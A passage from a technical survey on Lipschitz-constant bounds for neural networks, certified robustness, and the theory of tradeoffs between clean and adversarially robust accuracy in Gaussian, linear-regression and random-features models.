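In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) point out that the numerator 1 in ECLipsE-Fast's formula can be replaced by any number between 0 and 2 and the bound will still be valid. In the example, 1.3 lowers the bound to 1.24, and numbers close to 2 bring it close to 1. They also derive formulas that are quicker to compute because they replace σ with sums over the rows of the matrix. The gains are modest. The bound for an MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer fell from 18.79 to 17.32, and the bound for a random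 100-layer network fell from 74.57 to 67.64. No formula gave the lowest bound in every case, so they recommend computing all of them and keeping the lowest result.

Xu and Sivaranjani's 2025 tests show how much accuracy each shortcut loses. For the larger network below, they split LipSDP into blocks of ten layers and ran it on three processor cores, because the unsplit version exceeded their one-hour limit.

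| Method | Bound, 25 layers of 60 neurons | Time | Bound, 70 layers of 120 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 106,596 | not reported | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | not reported |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 7.9 | 417 s | 32,328 | 1,604 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 30.6 | 186 s | 678,056 | 412 s |
| ECLipsE | 34.2 | 44 s | 67,676 | 771 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 270 | 0.05 s | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 0.56 s |

ECLipsE's bound on the smaller network is more than four times LipSDP-Neuron's. The bound is looser because ECLipsE chooses each matrix Tₖ based only on the next layer. With the right matrices, the same recursion would reproduce LipSDP's optimum. The gap grows with depth: for networks with 40 neurons per layer, ECLipsE was 1.3 times looser at 5 layers and 4.2 times looser at 25.

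These networks have random weights, for which the norm product is an especially loose bound. On the trained MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues, ECLipsE's bound was only a third lower than the norm product.

### Convolutions and attention

All of these tests used fully connected networks, whereas image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position. A convolution can be written as an ordinary weight matrix, but a layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 outputs, and LipSDP would need a row for each.

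*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* avoids this by treating a convolution as a dynamical system that moves across the image, so the constraints don't have to list every pixel. The method, GLipSDP, also handles pooling layers, which summarize neighbouring values, and works through the network layer by layer. On Xu and Sivaranjani's smaller fully connected networks, it matched LipSDP-Neuron to every reported digit. It also bounded a network with 70 layers of 60 neurons in about nine minutes without splitting it. The bound was 201, compared with 1,760 from LipSDP in ten-layer blocks. With 80 neurons per layer it ran for more than an hour, so width is its main limit.

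Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, raise a more basic problem. Their central operation, dot-product attention, has no finite global Lipschitz constant. It replaces each item in a sequence by a weighted average of all the items, and the weights are proportional to the exponentials of dot products. Take three items that are single numbers: t, s and −s. The new value of the first is

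(t·exp(t²) + s·exp(ts) − s·exp(−ts)) / (exp(t²) + exp(ts) + exp(−ts))

At t = 0 its slope with respect to t is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10, and grows without limit as s increases. So no bound of the kind described so far can cover standard attention on all inputs. A finite constant exists if the items stay within a bounded region, but it depends on the size of that region.

### The case against a global constant

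Ordinary networks have the same problem in a milder form. A network's steepest region determines its global constant, even if that region contains only images of pure static, so the constant may be a poor guide to how the network behaves near real photographs.

The function relu(x + 1) − relu(x) is flat except between −1 and 0. If all the data lie near x = 5, no small perturbation changes the output, but every valid global bound is still at least 1. LipSDP cannot account for where the function is flat because it ignores the biases. Kuang and colleagues show that ignoring the biases can make such a bound infinitely loose for sine activations. The function sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, but a method that uses only the range of slopes must allow for the two terms reinforcing each other.

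ECLipsE-Gen-Local responds by bounding the network only within a ball of radius r around a chosen input. At each layer it takes three steps.

1. Run the network on the centre of the ball to find the value z entering each neuron.
2. Use the matrix carried forward to bound the Lipschitz constant Lᵢ from the network's input to that neuron. Everywhere in the ball, the value entering the neuron then lies between z − rLᵢ and z + rLᵢ.
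3. Replace the activation's general slope limits by its limits on this interval.

A ReLU neuron's slope is 1 if its interval is entirely positive and 0 if its interval is entirely negative. For the function above, with centre 5 and r = 1, both neurons are always active, so their contributions cancel and the bound is 0. The biases now affect the bound because they help determine z.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested how much the local bound shrinks as the ball gets smaller, using a random five-layer network with 128 neurons per layer. The norm product was 67. The local bound was 12.2 for a radius of 5, 1.6 for a radius of 1/5, and 0.235 for a radius of 1/625. The slope at the centre, which no valid bound can go below, was also 0.235, so the bound at the smallest radius is essentially exact. A faster version, which uses formulas instead of solving small optimization problems, did not get below 10.3.

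In one of the paper's most striking comparisons, the local bound for a random network with 40 layers of 100 neurons was about 5 × 10⁻⁵, while LipSDP-Neuron, applied in blocks, gave 443. The paper describes the local bound as more than 10⁷ times tighter, though the ratio of its own figures is about 8.6 million. Much of this gap arises because LipSDP's bound covers all inputs, while the local bound covers only a ball of radius 1, in which the network is almost constant.

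### Certifying images

The certificate from the previous section, which divides the score gap by √2·L, can use a local bound for L. The local bound holds only inside the ball, so the certified radius can't exceed r.

Xu and Sivaranjani applied this to an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a penalty on its slopes. It was at least 98% accurate and had a norm product of 236. With that bound, even a score gap of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.03, where 1 is the difference between a black and a white pixel. The local bounds gave an average certified radius 6.14 times as large. At every radius tested, the penalized classifier had lower average local bounds and fewer failures under a PGD attack than one trained in the ordinary way.

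In this small demonstration, Xu and Sivaranjani computed local bounds at only 20 test images and compared them with the norm product, the weakest global bound. A global bound also has the practical advantage that one computation covers every image, whereas a local bound needs a new computation for each.

### Training a network to have a low bound

Another way to deal with loose bounds is to change the network. For instance, dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes the product of the norms 1, so a ReLU network has L ≤ 1 and its certified radius is at least the score gap divided by √2. Keeping the network accurate under such a limit is difficult.

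Pauli and colleagues, who corrected LipSDP, based their training scheme on it. The scheme alternates between a step that lowers the ordinary loss and a step that solves a semidefinite program to control the Lipschitz bound. One version penalizes the bound, as in the MNIST experiment in the previous section, and another keeps it below a chosen value throughout training. Both versions solve semidefinite programs repeatedly, which restricts them to small networks.

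Later designs build the constraint into the layers. In the Sandwich layers of Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester (2023), the trainable parameters can take any values, and a formula converts them into weights that satisfy LipSDP's condition, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network without solving a semidefinite program.

Fazlyab and three co-authors returned to the problem in 2023 with *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. A low L alone doesn't make a network robust, so their training objective aims to increase the certified radius directly. It rewards a larger score gap and penalizes the network's sensitivity in the directions that would close that gap. This requires a Lipschitz bound that is differentiable and quick to compute.

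Kuang and colleagues argue that the plain norm product may be good enough for training. It is loose for an arbitrary network, but an optimizer that must keep the product low can search for weights that make it nearly exact. They also replace ReLU with a layer that outputs both cos(x) and sin(x) for each neuron. The combined slope of this pair is always 1, so no neuron can go dead and leave the bound higher than necessary. The pair also makes biases unnecessary, since a shifted sine wave is a weighted sum of an unshifted sine and cosine. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, so both weights are zero and the bound is correctly zero.

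With this design they got lower cross-entropy than Sandwich layers and three other Lipschitz-limited designs at most of the bounds they tested. They also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, under a Lipschitz limit of 1 in a norm learned with the weights. The reconstruction error was 12–24% lower than with principal component analysis, the standard linear method. So a bound that is poor for checking a finished network can still be a good constraint during training if the architecture suits it.

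### Keeping a feedback loop stable

Control engineers use Lipschitz bounds to check systems in which a neural network controls a machine. The network takes the machine's state as input and outputs an action, the action changes the state, and an error can grow each time this loop repeats.

The simplest guarantee is the small-gain argument. Suppose the state is a single number that evolves as

x(k + 1) = a·x(k) + b·f(x(k))

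where f is the network. Start two runs from different states. Each step multiplies their distance by at most |a| + |b|L, so if this number is below 1 the runs converge. The test needs only L, however deep the network is.

The small-gain test can also be inconclusive for a stable system. Let a = 0.5, b = −0.8, and let f have slopes between 0 and 1, so L may be as large as 1. The small-gain factor is then 1.3, which is too large to prove stability, because L limits the size of the network's response but ignores its direction. Here the network always pushes against the state, so the distance is actually multiplied by a number between −0.3 and 0.5.

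In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) keep some of this information without putting every neuron into the final check. They describe the network with a more general quadratic inequality, which includes a term multiplying the change in the network's input by the change in its output, and they adjust this inequality to suit the machine. A fast method such as ECLipsE handles the early layers. The size of the final matrix then depends on the machine and the widths of the last two layers, not on the network's depth.

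The bounds are on the incremental gain, which measures how strongly a difference in outside disturbances can affect the system's behaviour. Smaller bounds are better. In a synthetic example with 60 layers of 50 neurons, the full semidefinite program gave 6.41, the new method 6.46 and the best small-gain test 7.14. At 80 layers, the full program ran out of memory on a 16 GB laptop, as did a version split by chordal sparsity. The new method ran on networks of up to 5,000 layers, or 250,000 neurons, where it gave 6.92 against 7.61 for small gain.

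They also tested a simulated spacecraft docking, in which a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a conventional controller and each thruster may be off by 5%. The bounds were 1.15 for the full program, 1.23 for the new method and 1.79 for small gain.

The best of these results up to 100 layers used EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum and approaches that optimum by gradient steps. But when Xu and Sivaranjani ran its solver, LipDiff, it gave bounds above the norm product on most of their deep networks. The two papers used different networks, and a gradient method that stops far from the optimum gives a loose bound even when the optimum is tight.

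The new method can also end without an answer, which doesn't mean that the system is unstable. Wang and colleagues prove that if the answer is positive, any two runs facing the same uncertainty converge to each other. The runs may still never settle, and the paper constructs an example in which the uncertain part of the system keeps changing and both runs follow it. If at least one run is known to settle at a point, every other run settles there too.

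## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Lipschitz bounds measure how robust a given network is, but they don't determine whether a robust network has to make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Experiments on images can't settle this, because nobody knows the exact distribution of images or the accuracy of the best possible classifier. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) instead studies classes with Gaussian distributions, for which it derives the best ordinary classifier and the best robust one, which generally differ.

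### Why the robust decision cannot be made point by point

The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible clean error. If the distribution is known, it can treat each input separately, because the choice at one input doesn't affect the errors at any other. At a given x, it multiplies each class's share of the data by that class's density at x and picks the class with the largest product.

Robust error can't be minimized by choosing the label at each point separately. An example counts as correct only if the classifier gives the right label to every point within ε of it, so the label at x affects all examples within ε of x. One has to choose the regions for all the labels together, taking into account how many examples lie near their edges.

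### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose a share π of the examples is positive and the rest negative. Positive inputs follow a Gaussian with mean μ, negative inputs one with mean −μ, and every coordinate has variance 1. Let q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is 0 for equal shares and positive if positives are rare. The Bayes classifier predicts "positive" when

x·μ > q/2

For an adversary with ℓ2 perturbations of length up to ε, where ε is less than ‖μ‖, Dobriban and colleagues prove that an optimal robust classifier predicts "positive" when

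(1 − ε/‖μ‖) x·μ > q/2

This is the Bayes classifier for a harder problem, in which both means are ε closer to the origin. The lowest possible robust error equals the lowest possible clean error of that problem. The proof has four steps.

1. Rewrite the robust error. The adversary can flip a positive example if it lies within ε of the region labelled negative. The robust error on positives is therefore the probability of that region after enlarging it by ε on all sides. The same holds for negatives with the labels swapped.
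2. Replace the regions by half-spaces. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all regions with a given probability, a half-space gains the least when enlarged. Swap the region labelled negative for a half-space with the same probability under the positive class, and the region labelled positive for one with the same probability under the negative class. Both half-spaces have edges perpendicular to μ.
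3. Make the half-spaces fit together. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test, guarantees that they leave no gap. If they overlap, trimming them until they meet can only lower the errors.
4. Choose the threshold. The worst attack on a linear rule, a push of length ε straight towards the boundary, has the same effect as moving the means, so the Bayes formula for the moved means gives the threshold.

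The first three steps also prove that, for any classifier, some threshold on x·μ has clean and robust errors that are both at least as low. So even a deep network with unlimited data can't avoid the tradeoff in this setting.

Dobriban and colleagues also claim that every nearly optimal robust classifier in one dimension must be nearly linear, but their bound is weaker than that. It applies to classifiers whose robust error is close to the Bayes classifier's clean error, and for a fixed ε even the best robust classifier has a robust error some distance above that.

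### A worked example

In a one-dimensional example with means of 1 and −1 and ε = 0.5, equal class shares make q equal to 0, so both optimal thresholds are 0. The clean error is 15.9% and the robust error is 30.9%. Attacks nearly double the error, but there is no tradeoff because the same threshold minimizes both errors.

If only 20% of the examples are positive, then q = ln 4 and the Bayes threshold is 0.693. The robust threshold is 0.693/(1 − 0.5) = 1.386.

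| Error | Threshold 0.693 | Threshold 1.386 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, all examples | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| Robust, all examples | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Clean, positives only | 37.9% | 65.0% |
| Robust, positives only | 57.7% | 81.2% |
| Clean, negatives only | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Robust, negatives only | 11.6% | 3.0% |

The two classes are equally likely at 0.693, so the Bayes classifier puts its threshold there. But the adversary can push examples across the threshold from up to 0.5 away on either side. The negatives it can push across make up 5.7% of the data and the positives 3.9%, so moving the threshold to the right lowers the robust error. Each threshold between 0.693 and 1.386 gives a different trade-off between standard error and robust error, and no classifier of any kind improves on any of them in both.

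A rule that ignores the input and always answers "negative" has an error of 20% with or without an attack. Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than this rule, and the best robust rule improves on the 20% error by only 1.4 percentage points.

The robust rule achieves this gain by making the rare class less robust than before. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) proves a similar result for another Gaussian model, in which the rare class's errors grow with the imbalance and adversarial training leaves that class more vulnerable than ordinary training does. Newer methods try to correct this during training. For example, the method in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) regularly measures which classes the model mistakes for which others under attack, and uses the results to reweight the loss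 and widen the weakest boundaries.

Class imbalance can also increase the robust rule's clean error, as Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) prove in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*. By contrast, ordinary classification gets easier as one class becomes more common, because guessing that class is right more often. In the example with ε = 0.6, reducing the positives from 50% to 30% lowers the Bayes classifier's clean error from 15.9% to 13.9% but raises the robust rule's from 15.9% to 17.1%.

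### Three classes

With three classes, the best robust classifier may stop predicting one of them. Dobriban and colleagues consider three Gaussians on a line, with class shares of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. If the means are −1, 0 and 1, the Bayes classifier assigns points between −0.346 and 0.346 to the middle class.

When ε = 0.4, the band is narrower than 2ε, so the adversary can push every middle example out of it. The band then contributes nothing to robust accuracy, and it raises the robust error because the adversary can push examples of the outer classes into it. Dropping the middle class and splitting the line at 0 raises the clean error from 39.8% to 41.1% but lowers the robust error from 58.0% to 49.2%.

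The same reasoning rules out every band narrower than 2ε, so the best band is either empty or wider than 2ε. As the class shares change, the optimum must at some point jump from one to the other. With these means and equally common outer classes, when the middle class's share reaches about 42%, the best robust rule switches from never predicting that class to predicting it everywhere between −2.34 and 2.34. The Bayes classifier's thresholds, by contrast, move continuously as the shares change.

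Equal shares no longer prevent a tradeoff. A share of one third is below 42%, so the robust rule drops the middle class, and the clean error rises from 41.1% to 43.9%. (For equal shares and ε = 0.3, Dobriban and colleagues report a lowest robust error of about 0.56. That is the error of the rule that keeps the middle class. By their own theorem, dropping it is better and gives 0.49.)

They prove these rules optimal among classifiers that cut the line into one interval per class, and conjecture that no other classifier does better. They prove the conjecture when the middle class is rare enough, and also among classifiers that either ignore the middle class or keep the two outer regions more than 2ε apart. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still lists the general multi-class case as open.

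### Many weak features

Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the best linear rule soft-thresholds each coordinate of μ, moving it ε towards zero, or setting it to zero if its magnitude is less than ε. The rule therefore ignores any feature whose mean the adversary can cancel. Dobriban and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal only among linear rules. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate a result by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal that no classifier does better when the classes are equally common. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues extend this result to classes that are not equally common.

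Under this adversary, the tradeoff between clean and robust error can be large for two equally common classes. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a hundred others have means of 0.2, with the signs reversed for the negative class. The Bayes classifier combines all 101 features and has a clean error of 1.3%. At ε = 0.3 its robust error is 72%, because the adversary can reverse the signs of the hundred weaker features' means. The robust rule uses only the first feature, which lowers the robust error to 24% but raises the clean error to 15.9%.

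At ε = 0.1 the weak features survive soft-thresholding, and the clean error rises only from 1.3% to 1.6%. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that for equal shares and small enough ε, the loss of clean accuracy grows at most in proportion to ε². In this example their bound applies up to about ε = 0.12. They also show that the loss vanishes only under a strict symmetry. With independent features of equal variance, all the nonzero means must have the same size, of at least ε.

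*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had used the same mechanism in the best-known argument for an inherent tradeoff. In its model, one "robust" feature equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The many other features are Gaussian, with a tiny mean η in the direction of the label. Averaging them predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy, but an adversary with ε = 2η can make them look like they came from the other class.

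They prove that in this setting, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. To reach 99%, a classifier must be right in at least four fifths of the cases where the robust feature is wrong, so it has to rely on the weak features in those cases. But the adversary can make an ordinary example look like one of those cases, and the classifier will then usually get it wrong. A classifier that uses only the robust feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. More data cannot remove this trade-off, because it comes from the data distribution itself.

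### The argument from separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that real images don't behave like Gaussian classes, which overlap, so that some inputs could belong to either class. If the classes were at least 2r apart, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r. It would assign each input to the class with the nearest possible member. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an example less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays the same. The classifier's scores are these distances divided by r, so their Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r.

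Yang and colleagues then measured the distances between differently labeled images in four datasets. The closest two such images in the CIFAR-10 training set are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, more than three times the 0.062 needed for the usual ε of 8/255. Differently labeled images in MNIST are also far enough apart, as are those in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and a subset of ImageNet after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images.

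This shows that the images in these collections are separated, but the theorem requires more than that. In high dimensions, examples can lie far apart even when the classes overlap. Dan and colleagues describe two classes in which each of d features has a mean of 6/√d or −6/√d. An ordinary classifier errs about once in a billion cases. With ε = 6/√d, however, the adversary can cancel every mean, and no classifier does better than guessing. For 3,072 features, as in a CIFAR-10 image, ε is 0.11. Among 50,000 examples, even the closest two from different classes would differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, so the examples would easily pass the separation test.

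Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test sets. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, some attacked images no longer looked like their original label, which is another reason for doubt.

The training results are stronger evidence that robustness need not reduce accuracy as much as observed. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images, and 93.5% under a PGD attack, compared with 83.5% and 43.5% of test images. The network was both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but did not generalize well to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, helped somewhat, raising the robust accuracy of one method, TRADES, from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its clean accuracy.

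Later progress supports this. The robust model that held the CIFAR-10 record in July 2026 has clean accuracy ten points higher than that network's and much higher robust accuracy at the same ε. Robustness therefore did not require losing those ten points. Unequal class sizes cannot explain the remaining gap to ordinary classifiers, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class. Weak features and crowded classes might still explain it.

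### From Gaussians to images

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, replace the Gaussian assumption with much weaker ones. They assume that the densities are continuous and that the difference between the two classes' densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. If that boundary is smooth, the best robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of it. If it has corners, the distance between the two boundaries may grow like √ε. The Gaussian example is consistent with the linear bound, since its threshold of 0.693/(1 − ε) moves by about 0.693ε when ε is small.

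Morris and colleagues contrast this result with earlier impossibility results for simple classifiers. They describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as covering linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let ε shrink, whereas Tsipras and colleagues choose an ε large enough to reverse the weak features. Nobody has measured the constants that determine whether an ε of 8/255 counts as small for photographs.

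Emmanouilidis and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins and Penn, fine-tune a pretrained image encoder so that its outputs for each class roughly follow a Gaussian, then apply a classical Gaussian classifier to those outputs. On CIFAR-10 they report 90.1% clean accuracy and 78.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 86.2% and 54.4% for an earlier method, SmoothAdv. On ImageNet they report 45.7% certified accuracy at radius 1, well below the 67.0% of a much slower method based on diffusion models.

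These percentages are not strictly certificates, because the radius depends on the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate using a method called CLEVER. Yang and colleagues say CLEVER gives a lower bound, but a certificate needs an upper bound. The guarantee also weakens as the outputs depart from a Gaussian mixture. To keep that loss below ten percentage points, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch, must stay below 0.02.

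Even if an image classifier can be both accurate and robust, training may not find one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size there are families of distributions where every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn.

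## Do more data or more parameters reduce the cost of robustness?

The rules in the previous section were optimal for a known distribution. A real model learns from a limited number of examples, n, and its estimation errors add to the cost of robustness. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates both parts of this cost for a model that predicts a number instead of a class.

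### The error under attack

Each input x has d coordinates, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is y = x·θ₀ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². A linear model with coefficients θ predicts x·θ, and its loss is the squared error. The adversary may add to the input any δ with ℓ2 length up to ε.

As with the linear classifier in the first section, this shifts the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖, and a perturbation along θ reaches that limit. The adversary picks the sign that enlarges the error, so

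max over δ of (y − (x + δ)·θ)² = (|y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖)²

The unperturbed error y − x·θ is Gaussian with variance s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖², and its average size is s√(2/π). Expanding the square and averaging gives

clean error = s²

robust error = s² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖θ‖·s + ε²‖θ‖²

The clean error depends only on how far θ is from θ₀. The robust error also depends on the length of θ, because larger coefficients magnify the perturbation.

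### The tradeoff that binds every algorithm

Among all θ of a given length up to ‖θ₀‖, the one pointing in the direction of θ₀ is closest to θ₀, so it has both the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error. The models with the best tradeoffs are therefore θ₀ multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. No algorithm that outputs a linear model can improve on them, even with unlimited data and computing power.

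When ‖θ₀‖ = 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and ε = 0.5, the true coefficients have a clean error of 0.25 and a robust error of 0.90. Shrinking them to 70% of their size raises the clean error to 0.34 and lowers the robust error to 0.79. The lowest robust error, 0.787, occurs at about 73%. If ε rises above 1.12, the linear model with the lowest robust error always predicts 0.

Part of this tradeoff comes from the definition of the attack. When the adversary moves x along θ₀, the correct answer x·θ₀ changes too, but the loss still compares the prediction with the old y, so even the true model is penalized for following the change. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) calls a perturbation consistent only if it leaves the true score x·θ₀ unchanged. Then the adversary in the example may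 move x only at right angles to θ₀. Such moves don't change the predictions of θ₀ or any shrunken copy of it, so the tradeoff disappears. Consistent attacks can succeed only if θ points in the wrong direction, which it always does to some extent when data is limited.

### How the number of examples matters

Limited data raises the error of ordinary least squares, which minimizes the squared error on the training examples. For large d, estimation noise adds σ²/(n/d − 1) to the clean error. In the example, with twice as many training examples as dimensions, the clean error is 0.50 and the robust error is 1.44, which is worse than the robust error of 1.25 from always predicting 0. With ten times as many training examples as dimensions, the clean error falls to 0.28 and the robust error to 0.96.

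When data are scarce, shrinking the coefficients can lower both the clean and the robust error. At n/d = 2, multiplying the least-squares estimate by 0.8 lowers the clean error from 0.50 to 0.45 and the robust error from 1.44 to 1.13, because it also shrinks the estimation noise. With unlimited data there is no estimation noise, so any shrinking raises the clean error.

Adversarial training has a similar effect because its loss contains ‖θ‖. Javanmard and colleagues prove that when n and d grow in proportion, the clean and robust errors of the trained model converge to exactly computable values. When n is smaller than d, training with a small or moderate ε lowers the clean error. At n/d = 10, this benefit almost disappears, and increasing ε soon raises the clean error. Similarly, in experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training gave better clean accuracy than ordinary training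 only when there were few examples.

Varying the ε used in training while keeping the test attack fixed produces a curve of clean and robust errors. As n/d increases toward infinity, this curve approaches the limit set by the shrunken copies of θ₀. More data can therefore remove the error caused by estimation noise, but not the tradeoff between clean and robust error that remains when θ₀ is known. In simulations with d = 1,000, the errors closely matched the theory.

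The link with shrinking also holds during training. Sabelli (2026) shows in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* that stochastic gradient descent on the adversarial loss behaves like ordinary least squares with a penalty on ‖θ‖² whose strength changes as training proceeds. As a result, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust model, even without label noise, whereas one can for ordinary least squares without noise.

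Robust classification can also require more data than ordinary classification. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) describes a 2018 proof that, for a mixture of Gaussians under ℓ∞ attacks, robust learning can take on the order of √d times as many examples as ordinary learning.

### When adversarial training changes nothing

If a linear model has more coefficients than examples, many choices of θ fit the training data exactly. Ordinary gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that ℓ2 adversarial training has this same solution for every ε up to a threshold. (The first author is Antônio Ribeiro of Uppsala University, not Penn's Alejandro Ribeiro.)

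A single training example shows why. Let x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and y = 5. The best θ of length t points along x and predicts 5t, so for t up to 1 the adversarial loss is (5 − 5t + εt)². If ε is below 5, raising t lowers the loss until the fit is exact at t = 1. If ε is above 5, the best choice is t = 0. By contrast, a penalty on ‖θ‖² always leaves some error, because near an exact fit, reducing the squared error further gains almost nothing.

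With n examples, the threshold depends on the data. For perpendicular inputs of length √d and outputs of ±1, it is √(d/n), so it increases with the number of features d. It also increased with the number of features in simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues with 60 examples. In the Gaussian model of Javanmard and colleagues, the threshold slowly falls to zero as n and d grow together, because the largest outputs become more extreme. Adversarial training can therefore still help in this model at small ε.

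More features can make the minimum-norm interpolator more or less robust, depending on the attack. Under an ℓ2 attack, the square root of its robust error exceeds the square root of its clean error by at most ε‖θ‖. In the example with perpendicular inputs, ‖θ‖ = √(n/d), so extra features lower this bound. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values replaces ‖θ‖ in the bound, and this sum can be √d times as large as ‖θ‖.

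### Wider networks

In linear regression, adding parameters also adds input dimensions, so the two effects are hard to separate. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) separates them with a random-features model, a network with one hidden layer in which the weights into that layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. The data still come from a noisy linear function. In the limit where the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of hidden neurons N grow to infinity with fixed ratios between them, an exact formula gives the robust error of the adversarially trained model.

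The proof has four steps.

1. Solve for the attack. The neurons' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a perturbation of length ε changes most neurons' inputs only slightly. Few ReLU neurons switch on or off, and the network responds almost linearly. The worst loss is again the square of the original error plus ε times a sensitivity.
2. Replace the sensitivity, which depends on the input, by its typical value. The two nearly coincide for all but a vanishing share of the examples.
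3. Replace each neuron's output by half its input plus independent Gaussian noise. In the limit this leaves the robust error unchanged.
4. Simplify the remaining random matrix. Training becomes a min-max problem containing a term uᵀXθ, where X is a Gaussian matrix and u has one entry per example. The convex Gaussian minimax theorem allows one to replace this term by ‖θ‖(g·u) + ‖u‖(h·θ), where g and h are random Gaussian vectors. One can then solve for the best directions of θ and u, which leaves an optimization over five numbers.

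Javanmard and colleagues used the fourth step for linear regression. The version for random features is harder because the neurons' outputs are correlated. The formula closely matched simulations with 300 examples in 100 dimensions.

Without an adversary, the formula reproduces "double descent". As the width increases, the test error falls, then rises to a peak where N = n and the network can just fit every example, and then falls again. The error is lowest at infinite width.

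With an adversary, increasing the width often raises the robust error. For noiseless data with n/d = 3 and ε up to 0.5, the robust error is lowest at a finite width above n and rises at greater widths. For ε = 0.1 and n/d of at least 100, one of the plots shows the robust error rising over the whole range of widths. The peak in robust error also moves to greater widths as ε increases.

When ε is 1 or more, the trained network does worse under attack than always predicting 0, whatever its width. But at the paper's noise variance of 0.5, no linear model does better than always predicting 0 once ε exceeds 1.02, according to the formula for linear regression.

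These results don't imply that large networks are less robust in general. The true function is linear, so a network barely wider than the input dimension could represent it well. With a thousand examples per dimension, a width of 1% of n is ten times the input dimension. The training also minimizes the adversarial loss exactly, with no early stopping. For random-features classifiers, Vilucchio and colleagues find that the effect of extra parameters depends on how robustness is measured. If only consistent attacks are counted, more parameters can reduce the error, although this trend can reverse at extreme sizes.

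### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

A well-known theorem seems to point the other way. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) consider models with N parameters of limited size that fit n noisy examples more closely than the noise level. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the closeness of the fit, the Lipschitz constant satisfies

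L ≥ √(nd/N)

Inputs here have length about 1. While about n parameters can be enough to fit the data, keeping L bounded takes about nd.

The proof estimates how likely a smooth function is to fit random labels. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on almost all inputs. Such a function cannot often be near both +1 and −1, so its chance of fitting all n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with N parameters can represent roughly exp(N) distinguishable functions, so probably none of them fits unless N is at least about nd/L².

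The limit on parameter size matters because Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with huge weights that violates the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves a version without this limit for two-layer ReLU networks, up to one logarithmic factor. Each neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so a small Lipschitz constant limits every bend, however large the weights are.

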